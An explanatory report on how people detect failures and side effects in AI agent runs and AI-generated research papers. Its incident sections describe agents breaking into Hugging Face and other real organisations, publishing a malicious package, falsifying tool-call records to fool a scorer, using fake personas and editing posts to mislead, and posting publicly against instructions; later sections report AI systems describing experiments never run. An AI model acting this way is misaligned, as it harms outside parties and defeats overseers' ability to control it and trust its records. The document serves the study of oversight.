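The 40.3% agreement is far better than chance, since two readers who picked steps at random would almost never choose the same one. In the largest group of disagreeing pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 apart. This suggests that the readers had different explanations of the failure, because imprecision alone would mostly produce small gaps. They agreed somewhat more often, in 66.1% of pairs, on which member of the agent team was responsible.

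The contrast between the two kinds of judgement comes from different studies, with different tasks and readers. Part of the contrast also comes from the questions themselves, because a reader choosing between success and failure has two options and a reader looking for a root cause has about 150. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for the greater difficulty of finding a root cause.

In a smaller study, *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators had the simpler task of identifying which steps contained an error. They inspected all 1,373 steps of 50 failed runs, and each had to cite specific evidence for every error, such as a tool result that the agent had contradicted. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was still only 0.538, and it fell to 0.378 when they judged what became of each error.

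### Why an error may have no single location

In one of the runs that Zhang and colleagues studied, a team of agents plans a trip. In steps 73 to 77, the accommodation agent records the nightly prices of several properties as two-night totals. The team eventually selects the property in step 74. Later steps repeat the wrong total, and when the team corrects another part of the budget, it leaves the accommodation cost unchanged. The benchmark's answer is step 73, where the misunderstanding first appears. A reader could also defend step 74, which contains the only wrong price that affected the plan, or a later check that should have caught the error.

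Responsibility can be equally hard to divide when one agent instructs another. At step 27 of a software repair run, one agent told another to write a function to read package information, but didn't mention that the existing code had to call it. Readers may disagree about whether to blame the instruction or the agent that followed it without noticing the gap. Zhang and colleagues' rule is to assign the error to the instruction if it was already there. This makes the labels more consistent, but a different rule would be just as reasonable.

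Definitions of the root cause are often counterfactual. Qi and colleagues look for the earliest step where acting correctly, and continuing correctly afterward, would have turned the failure into a success. Their annotators judge this by reading, without rerunning the agent to check. Several steps may meet the condition, since the right price at any of several points would have saved the travel plan. Choosing the earliest gives a single answer only if readers agree on when the trouble began.

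The reader also has to pick the decisive error out of many harmless ones. The 50 runs that Qi and colleagues examined contained an average of 7.6 errors each, a conservative count that includes only errors all three annotators marked. Of the 331 non-decisive errors, the agents later repaired 62%, and another 7% had no effect. In one case, the agent counted four search results as two but never used the number. A reader who stops at the first mistake will therefore often have found one that didn't matter.

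*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by marking three points in a run instead of one. It examines 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that work through a terminal. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered at around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at around step 16. Readers could therefore give different answers about where a run went wrong and all be right, if each had a different point in mind.

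The delay can be much longer in desktop work, where a wrong entry stays in a file or database while the agent moves on. Hu and colleagues found a median of 17 steps between the root cause and the first clear sign of it. In 60% of the failures that became visible, the first sign came at the last step. One agent failed to open a user's order history at step 3 and built on that mistake for 40 steps, until it wrongly reported that it had finished. Someone reading from the beginning would have had little reason to stop at step 3.

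Readers can't save much time by concentrating on one part of the run either. The decisive error usually came early in the terminal runs, but in the web-search runs that Liang and colleagues studied, 46% of the critical errors were in the final third. Search agents tend to gather material first and commit to an answer later.

Hu and colleagues could trace errors more systematically because they built their tasks so that the correct value at every stage was known in advance. Few real jobs come with those values. Liang and colleagues instead allow for some ambiguity by having annotators mark both the critical step and the shortest stretch of messages within which any answer would be acceptable.

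The published collections probably make errors look easier to locate than they are, because researchers remove the most disputed runs. Zhang and colleagues excluded 60 of 1,200 runs. Liang and colleagues kept only the runs in which an annotator could identify the critical error and justify it from the record. Both choices are reasonable for a benchmark, which needs definite answers, but reviewers at work also have to judge the unclear cases.

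### AI pre-screening

Unaided reading takes so long that many teams first have an AI model mark suspect passages or draft the labels, which people then confirm, correct or reject. METR uses a similar method to find cheating in its evaluations. In the study of terminal agents, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a draft with supporting evidence for each run. Two people then independently reviewed the complete run and decided on the final labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels, compared with 0.538 for Qi and colleagues' annotators.

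Part of that agreement may come from the shared draft. Suppose a model drafts the root-cause step for 100 runs and gets 20 wrong. Both reviewers accept the 80 correct drafts, and each accepts a wrong draft 70% of the time. They will then both accept about 10 of the wrong drafts (0.7 × 0.7 × 20 = 9.8). They agree on at least 90 runs, but in about 10 of those they have both accepted a wrong draft. Kappa can't detect this, because its correction for chance assumes that the two reviewers reached their answers independently.

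Qi and colleagues tried to check for this problem when they built a larger benchmark. Their annotators saw drafts from three models and details of which requirements or tests the agent had failed. Kappa for the critical step was 0.91 on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding runs, which averaged 120. The coding figure leaves out 24 of the 110 runs, in which no two of the three annotators had chosen the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on the other 86 runs, and about 52% of the time on all 110.

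Between 31% and 77% of each model's drafts matched the final human label, depending on the model and the type of run. Qi and colleagues note that no single model consistently determined the outcome. This is somewhat reassuring, but the annotators may still have chosen from the three models' suggestions. It would be more informative to know how often they chose a step that no model had proposed.

People who don't see the model's verdict agree with it less. In Badave, Borse and colleagues' *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), an AI model and human reviewers separately checked for hallucinations in runs where agents answered questions about industrial equipment. The paper defines hallucinations as claims or actions that conflict with the evidence, the task or the agent's role. The reviewers flagged 153 of 224 runs, and the model flagged 141 of those 153. But the model also flagged about 37 runs that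 the reviewers passed, and agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only 0.456.

Those 37 runs could be false alarms by the model or hallucinations that the people missed. If they were real hallucinations, showing reviewers the model's verdict would have improved their accuracy as well as their agreement with the model. A fair test would be to give the draft to a random half of the readers, using runs with known errors, and compare how many errors each group finds. None of these studies did that, so the higher kappas are weak evidence that pre-screening makes people more accurate.

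Pre-screening saves the most time when people read only what the model has flagged, as in Pisupati and colleagues' study. Their annotators agreed with the strongest model about the location of roughly 88% of the errors it flagged, and accepted its explanation for about 65%. The annotators were also fairly consistent with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of 0.78 on 15 runs that all three read. The two percentages measure how often the model was right when it flagged an error, but not how many errors it missed. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up that information to save effort.

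The detection rate of such an arrangement is the product of two shares:

detection rate = share of errors the model flags × share of flagged errors the reader confirms

If the model flags 70% of the errors and the reader confirms 90% of those, together they find 63% of the errors. Even a reader who confirmed every flagged error would find only 70%. Someone who reads the complete run, as the annotators of the terminal agents did, can find errors the model didn't flag, but it takes much longer.

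### What reading a sample can find

A team with thousands of runs can also read a random sample in full. Suppose a fraction p of all runs is bad, for example because the agent cheated on a test or took a harmful action outside its task.

 A reader who opens a bad run recognises it with probability d. Any one reading then uncovers a bad run with probability pd, and uncovers nothing with probability 1 − pd. If the runs are independent, the chance of finding at least one bad run in n readings is

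1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, d = 0.5 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. A team that reads 100 runs will therefore probably find nothing, even though one run in a hundred is bad. The effort needed grows quickly as bad runs become rarer:

| Share of runs that are bad (d = 0.5) | Chance of finding one in 100 readings | Readings for a 95% chance | Hours at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
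| 10% | 99% | 59 | 30 |
| 1% | 39% | 598 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5,990 | 2,995 |

The same formula limits what a team can conclude from a clean sample. If nobody finds a bad run in 100 readings and d is 0.5, the true share of bad runs could still be as high as 5.9%, or 590 in 10,000 runs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The value of d is a guess. In most of the annotation studies, the readers knew that the run had failed and only had to find out why, which is easier than noticing that something is wrong. For comparison, the participants in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment found 48% of the defects in a short code change. The detection rate will also vary with the kind of fault. For example, readers may always notice when an agent copies an answer key but miss every price in the wrong unit. For faults that readers never recognise, d is zero, so a larger sample won't reveal them.

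Reading faster can be worthwhile if it doesn't reduce d too much. In 50 hours, a reader can spend 30 minutes on each of 100 runs or 10 minutes on each of 300. With p at 0.01, the chance of finding a bad run rises from 39% to 45% even if the quicker reading lowers d from 0.5 to 0.2. But the quicker reader will mostly find obvious faults.

The formula also assumes that bad runs are scattered at random. If an agent cheats only on a few tasks, a sample from other tasks will miss the cheating, so the sample should cover as many tasks as possible. A sample is much better at revealing a recurring problem than at catching every instance. Someone who reads 100 of 10,000 runs with d at 0.5 will catch, on average, one of every 200 bad runs.

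Pre-screening and sampling work better together. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are bad, and a model flags 500 runs, including 80 of the bad ones. Then 16% of the flagged runs are bad, and a person who reads 100 of them will almost certainly find several. The other 20 bad runs are among the 9,500 that the model didn't flag, and a person who reads 100 of those at random has only about a 19% chance of finding any. Most of the reading time should therefore go to the flagged runs, but a team also needs to read some of the others to learn what its model misses.

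## Actions an agent takes outside the work that is graded

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant someone had used to book gym classes reserved them further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, described this as achieving the user's task in a way the user had not explicitly approved. A grader that checked only whether the user had a booking would have given the assistant full marks.

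Removing the other customer was a collateral action, which is something an agent does during a run that affects the world outside the graded work product. An outcome check can't register such actions, because its result depends on the product alone:

score = g(work product)

When only the finished product is graded, two runs that hand over the same product get the same score. Suppose two agents repair a shop's order download with identical code, but one of them also deletes a colleague's backup, emails a supplier, opens a private folder to the public and logs in to another company's website. Both runs pass, and more tests wouldn't separate them because every test would examine the same code. To tell them apart, the grader needs a record of the run or of the systems the agent could reach.

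### Where an action leaves a trace

Who can notice a collateral action depends on where it leaves a trace:

| Trace | Example from the shop | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| In the work product | The agent opens a private folder by editing a settings file that is part of the code change | A code reviewer |
| In the run log | The agent reads customers' addresses that it didn't need | Someone who reads the trajectory, or an AI system that scans it |
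| In the wider environment | The agent empties a table in a shared database | A colleague who needs the table, or an administrator |
| Only with a third party | A program the agent left running keeps contacting a supplier's website after the log ends | The supplier |

Many actions leave several traces. If the agent emails a supplier, the log normally contains the message, but only the supplier knows what happened when somebody opened it. The traces also last for different lengths of time. Deleting a test machine deletes its files, while a supplier may keep a record of visitors for years. But the supplier may not know that a visitor was an agent, or whose agent it was.

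In 2026 several organisations disclosed incidents in which agents acted outside the graded work. Nearly all of them happened in cybersecurity tests, where agents are told to break into something and the usual safeguards are off, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent does harm. They are better evidence of who notices such actions in practice.

### The Hugging Face break-in

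In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

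The agents seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the benchmark's scorer worked. They expected it to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the right flag would have passed however an agent got it.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, which began on 11 July. It says it cut off the intruders' access on 13 July. It announced a security incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

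According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI thus took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to the run, and the link became clear only when the two companies compared records.

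OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using a similar message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through an internal software service, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, added restrictions, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

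Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand what it meant. The monitoring had worked, since the 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in and led staff to the right evaluation. The failure was in deciding what to do next, and a detection rate based on alerts would still count that day as a success.

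### How investigators handled 70,000 messages

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts. Reading the messages alone would take one person about 525 hours at half a minute each. Many transcripts were several million tokens long. If each were only one million tokens long, reading one would take 50 hours at the speed assumed earlier for web-search runs, and reading all of them would take 65,000 hours.

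The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 of credits this used for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators also found hard to check because short extracts made little sense without a lot of context.

Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. In a third case, a summary didn't make clear that an agent in the attack had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was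 not confident that it would have noticed.

To check whether their data was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. This check can't reveal activity that is missing from both the board and the transcripts. Agents also communicated in other places, though probably much less.

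Even a complete transcript may be wrong. METR found that in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had made the record of a tool call differ from what happened. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But METR's automatic search missed some known cases, and subtler changes would be harder to find. Anyone who relies on the run log to detect collateral actions needs a copy that the agent cannot alter.

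METR took no payment and agreed with OpenAI on the questions to investigate. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public details from the published version. METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The number of messages is fairly reliable, but the explanations of why agents joined the attack depend more on summaries that nobody could fully check.

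### Breaches that nobody had noticed

After OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar ones, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Claude models had been given exercises in which they had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's network. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercises. In six runs, the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The most serious case exposed credentials and several hundred rows of data from a live database.

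The earliest of these runs took place in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified all three incidents by the next day, so the oldest evidence had been in its logs for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

In one incident, an agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 systems, including one that belonged to a security company. Anthropic learned of the incident only through its own review.

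The six runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 100 of the runs at random would have had a 0.4% chance of opening any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. The review found them because Anthropic knew to look for signs of internet access in runs that should have had none. Before July nobody had a reason to search for that. Such a search finds only the type of action it is designed for, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how many incidents its review could have missed.

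There was a comparable delay before OpenAI learned that an agent had accessed a portal of Medicare, a government health insurance programme. The agent accessed the portal on 18 June, and OpenAI found out in August, at least six weeks later.

### The AISI runs

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, is unusual in giving both the number of incidents and the number of runs. To compare two simulated computer networks, AISI had seven models attempt a cybersecurity challenge on them, in 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (8.2%).

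| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These are not rates for ordinary use. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions.

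In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used accounts of several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the change. The pull request was a side effect that no AISI score would reflect, but the maintainer refused it in ordinary code review. When somebody challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, so later readers would have seen a misleading record.

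AISI found out separately on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the pull request, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran could have caught the behaviour sooner, and that it had none. It is now checking past evaluations for similar cases it may have missed.

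### Public actions that nobody can take back

Some actions outside the graded work have lasting effects even when someone notices them quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model's instructions were to post results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses, but it opened a pull request on GitHub, as the contest's rules specify.

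OpenAI says it closed the pull request quickly, but does not say who noticed it or how long that took. Other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. The model was at fault for publishing the method in the pull request, but the method was a real improvement, so someone grading the training result would have had good reason to give it a high mark.

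After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run, because a series of steps can have an unacceptable result even when each step looks fine. OpenAI then recreated a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than the previous safeguards, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. This is only a rough test because the model doesn't behave identically each time.

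Outsiders who find an agent's traces may have trouble identifying its owner. Fortune (2026) reports that agents used a public German wiki as a message board, and that the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. One agent then posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. Researchers outside OpenAI connected the accounts to the company partly because about half had names that referred to it. They also noticed that the activity stopped soon after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI, and concluded that OpenAI staff had probably found out and intervened. That is a reasonable guess, but the run logs would have shown whether it was right.

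### Comparing a system before and after a run

A grader can detect some collateral actions by examining the system as well as the product. The evaluator saves a copy of the files, databases and permissions before the run and another afterwards, and lists every difference. Removing the changes that the task allows leaves the ones to investigate:

unrequested changes = all differences − permitted differences

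For the agent that repaired the shop's order download, the comparison might look like this:

| Item | Before | After | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order download code | Fails on commas | Handles commas | Yes |
| Orders table | 4,200 rows | 4,200 rows | No change |
| Test customers table | 310 rows | 0 rows | No |
| Backup folder | Staff only | Open to anyone | No |

An ordinary test would check only the first row. The comparison also shows the emptied table and the open folder, and the evaluator doesn't have to predict either.

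Two benchmarks from 2024 penalize agents for changes the task didn't require. In AppWorld, agents carry out errands in simulated everyday apps, and the tests check that the required changes happened and that nothing else changed. In τ-bench, agents act as customer-service staff, and the grader compares the final database with the one a correct run would produce, so an agent that issued the right refund but also cancelled another order would fail. Both benchmarks use small, artificial worlds whose contents the evaluator knows completely.

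The list of permitted differences is harder to write for real work. An agent that repairs a program may reasonably install a library, create temporary files or update a settings file. The grader will fail good runs if the list is too narrow and miss harmful changes if it is too broad. Other people may also be using the system during the run. Giving the agent a private copy avoids that problem but rules out tasks that depend on colleagues or outside services.

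Comparing the two copies misses actions that leave no difference between them. Reading or copying private data may change nothing. An agent can also delete a file and restore it before the second copy is made, even if somebody needed the file in the meantime. Failed attempts can be missed too. During OpenAI's repeat tests, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, including other people's if its permissions extended to them. The command timed out, so a comparison would have shown nothing, although a team would want to know about the attempt.

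The comparison also covers only the systems that the evaluator has copied. In Anthropic's exercises, the damage was on the servers of companies that were not supposed to be involved, and comparing the test machines would have revealed little of it. A log of outgoing connections fills part of this gap, and unusual outgoing traffic alerted AISI. The log shows that an agent contacted an outside system, but someone still has to read the run to learn what the agent did there. AISI now plans to restrict which sites agents can reach in these tests, which would also leave fewer connections to check.

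## AI-generated research papers and reports under peer review and expert audit

Peer review is the usual check on a research paper, which has no test suite. A journal or conference sends the manuscript to several researchers, called referees, who score it and recommend whether to accept it. Agents can now produce a complete manuscript, from the idea and code to the figures and text. Some of these manuscripts have gone through peer review, and in a few cases people have also compared the paper with the code and results behind it.

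### What a referee can and cannot see

A careful referee can tell from the manuscript when a table contradicts the text, an obvious comparison is missing, or the conclusion claims too much. The manuscript doesn't show whether the code does what the methods section describes, how many runs the agent discarded, or why it reported one result and not another. Some authors attach their code, but checking it properly can take much longer than reading the paper.

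Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, distinguishes between judging a result's novelty, importance and validity. A referee who knows the field can often form a first opinion on novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure. Judging validity takes more work, because the referee has to find the evidence for each claim, identify unstated assumptions and check that the evidence supports the claim. Ma argues that human authors have this structure of claims, evidence and assumptions in mind and lose part of it when they turn it into prose, whereas an AI system may write the prose without any such structure.

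Referees have little time to check code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for 2026, or about four reviews per paper. Spending five more hours per review on checking code would add about 380,000 hours, or 190 years of full-time work.

Discarded runs matter because luck alone can produce a publishable result. Suppose an agent tries 50 changes to an existing method. None of them really helps, but each has a 5% chance of scoring higher by luck. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one beats the original is

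1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The agent then writes a paper about the change that worked. Every number in it may be accurate, and a referee who doesn't know about the other 49 trials has no reason to doubt the result.

### The AI Scientist-v2 at an ICLR workshop

The best-known test of human peer review took place in 2025, when Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, and several university researchers submitted three papers generated by their system, The AI Scientist-v2, to an ICLR workshop. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", focused on negative and unexpected results. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and they usually accept more preliminary work.

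*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes ideas and searches the literature for similar ones. It then writes and runs many versions of an experiment in parallel, tries to repair some of those that crash, and builds on the version that an AI model rates best. It repeats the chosen experiments to calculate averages, then writes the paper. Nobody edited the code, results or text of the submitted papers.

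However, people chose which papers to submit. The system generated about 40 ideas, and the team picked three. The system ran each of these several times, and the team picked the best manuscript from each set. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does so, so their result is weak evidence about the manuscripts the team did not pick.

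The workshop received 43 submissions in total. Its referees knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which ones. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists their scores, on a scale of 1 to 10:

| Subject of the paper | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to improve generalisation | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Detecting crop pests with deep learning | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
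| The effect of wrong labels on a model's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

The first paper's average review score was above the workshop's acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The team had agreed with the organisers beforehand to withdraw any paper that passed, because researchers had not yet decided whether to publish AI-generated work alongside human work. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers therefore skipped the final stage, at which they could still have rejected the paper. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, the organisers later confirmed that they would probably have accepted it.

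Sakana AI estimates that workshops of this kind accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conference. At the workshop rate, about two of three typical submissions would be accepted. Only one of the system's three papers was accepted, even though people had chosen which papers to submit, but three papers are far too few to measure a success rate.

### What the developers found in the successful paper

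The successful paper tested a penalty that discourages a neural network's internal representations from changing much between one step and the next. The idea was that this would help the network solve unfamiliar arithmetic expressions. The paper reported that it did not. When the developers inspected the manuscript and the code, they found several faults, only some of which a referee could have seen:

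| Fault | Could a referee see it in the manuscript? |
|---|---|
| A caption misinterprets a measure of error | Yes |
| The text contradicts a figure in which one model clearly does better | Yes |
| The paper credits a textbook instead of the inventors of the network type | Yes |
| The text doesn't make clear which part of the network the penalty affects | Yes, but the code is needed to settle the question |
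| About 57% of the data overlaps between training and testing | No |

The overlap is potentially the most serious fault, because a network can memorize the answers to questions in its training data. If 57% of the test questions had appeared in training and the network had memorized all of their answers, a score of 80% would mean that it had solved only (80 − 57) / 43, or about 53%, of the new questions. The paper was about how well networks handle new questions, so the overlap could undermine its main measurement.

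The unclear description seems to have misled at least one referee. The penalty applied to the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol as it enters the network. But the referee who gave the paper a 7 described the penalty as applying to the hidden state, the network's running memory, and reported being fairly confident. Another referee gave the paper a 6 and chose a confidence level that meant they had quite likely not understood central parts of it.

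The developers still considered the paper technically sound and a borderline acceptance for the workshop, but thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Although they have an interest in the system's success, they published the data overlap, which neither of the two reviews they reproduce mentions.

### An outside audit of the first AI Scientist

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently audited the system's predecessor in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran it with GPT-4o and asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They gave it starting code, one dataset of film ratings and two ideas, and it added ten ideas of its own. It classified all twelve as new, although several were established techniques.

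Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The system wrote manuscripts about the other seven, and four of the manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment tested a way of evaluating a program on fewer portions of the data than usual. The experiment was meant to compare settings of two, three, four and five, but the system's code used two every time. The system also did not rerun the standard method, and the new one appeared to perform better. Beel and colleagues point out that this is impossible, because the new method can only save energy. A referee who knew the method might have questioned the result, but would have needed the code to find the cause.

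Other faults were easy to see. Four manuscripts had problems such as missing figures, repeated material or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". One presented a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence that its method was energy-efficient, even though memory use had risen.

Beel and colleagues think an undergraduate might still pass a course with such a paper if the instructor didn't examine the code or experiments. Each manuscript cost about $6 in model fees and took about 3.5 hours of human work. The audit covered only one topic and one dataset, and used a model from May 2024, so its failure rates don't apply to current agents.

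### Checking papers against code and results

Better coding agents avoid some of these faults but not all. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built a system that starts from a published paper and its code and proposes an improvement. Claude Code then edits the program until its results beat the original's, for up to 50 attempts. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvements may be due to chance, the danger in the example of 50 trials.

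The system wrote 18 papers, six based on each of three published papers. The team chose one from each group of six and checked it against the code and results. They were well placed to do this because Miyai was the lead author of two of the three original papers. They found no citations to nonexistent works and no methods that improperly used the test data.

They did find that at least two of the three papers described experiments the system had never run, although its instructions prohibited this. The descriptions were in the secondary analyses, where Miyai and colleagues warn that human referees could easily overlook them. The papers also made claims that their figures didn't support and cited irrelevant work. One paper described an optional step that was in the code but the program never used.

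During development, the agent sometimes produced improvements that weren't real. One task was to distinguish pictures of known kinds of object from pictures of unknown kinds. The evaluation program followed the usual practice in the field and put the known and unknown pictures in separate batches. The agent's method adjusted its calculations using the statistics of each batch, so the calculations depended on which group the batch contained. In real use, known and unknown pictures could arrive together and the advantage could disappear. Miyai and colleagues say that a human expert would recognise the mistake immediately, but someone who didn't know how the program arranged the pictures would see only a better score.

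### How much the records of the work help an auditor

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, identified four faults in AI research systems that can be hard to see in a finished paper. A system may choose benchmarks that suit its method, let test data leak into training, misuse the measure of success, or decide what to report after seeing the results.

The study also tested how well audits could detect such faults, using a purpose-built dataset. Liu and colleagues report that audits of the manuscript alone were correct in 53.7% of cases, and that accuracy rose to 81.5% when the auditor also received records of the workflow. If half the cases contained a fault, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the manuscript alone would be almost useless for detecting faults.

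With the records, the share of wrong judgements fell from 46.3% to 18.5%. In their summary, Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the auditor was a person or an AI model, or how many errors were missed faults rather than false alarms. The 81.5% of judgements that were correct is therefore good evidence that the records contain useful information, but it can't be used as a detection rate for human experts.

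Mathematics allows a stricter check than other fields, which, as Ma points out, have no equivalent of a formal proof. An author can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, and a referee doesn't have to follow the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is larger than a million, because no such number exists. A person also has to judge whether the result is new and worth knowing.

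### Fabricated citations in accepted papers

Referees can check a paper's citations without seeing any code, but many evidently don't. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) analysed 100 apparently AI-fabricated citations in papers that NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2025. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, had automatically scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff had then examined each flagged citation. The 100 citations were in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, and three to five referees had reviewed each paper.

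People submitted these papers, and a fabricated citation doesn't show that AI did the research or wrote the rest of the text. GPTZero found only one or two fabricated citations in 92% of the affected papers.

Some of the citations should have been easy to spot, such as one that gave an author as "Firstname Lastname". Ansari classified 66 of the 100 as entirely invented and 27 as mixing real and false details. In four others, the main fault was a real identifier that belonged to a different paper. A referee who followed the link would have found a real paper and might not have noticed that its title and authors didn't match the citation. An earlier paper had already cited one of the nonexistent works, so an AI model may have repeated somebody else's error.

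The 53 papers are a minimum, because GPTZero didn't scan every accepted paper and its tool looks for citations to works that don't exist, not citations to real works that fail to support a claim. The figure also can't be used to calculate the referees' detection rate, because they may have caught fabricated citations in other papers that were then corrected or rejected.

### Checking the sources of a research report

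Research reports, such as reviews of the evidence for a government or company, depend even more on citations. Ansari mentions US government reports that needed corrections because of fabricated citations, and an A$98,000 refund by the consulting firm Deloitte.

A reader checking a citation can usually confirm that the source exists by searching a database, but has to read the source to judge whether it supports the claim. Miyai and colleagues stopped their system from citing nonexistent papers by having it retrieve references from a database. The system still cited some real papers in irrelevant contexts, mainly because it relied on summaries of their abstracts.

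Even when errors are rare, most long reports will contain at least one. If a report has 100 cited claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Checking every claim at five minutes each would take more than eight hours. A reader who checks 20 claims at random has only about a one-in-three chance of finding an error.

### AI referees and fabricated papers

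Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference. Researchers also deliberately use AI referees to compare research systems. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) evaluated four such systems this way.

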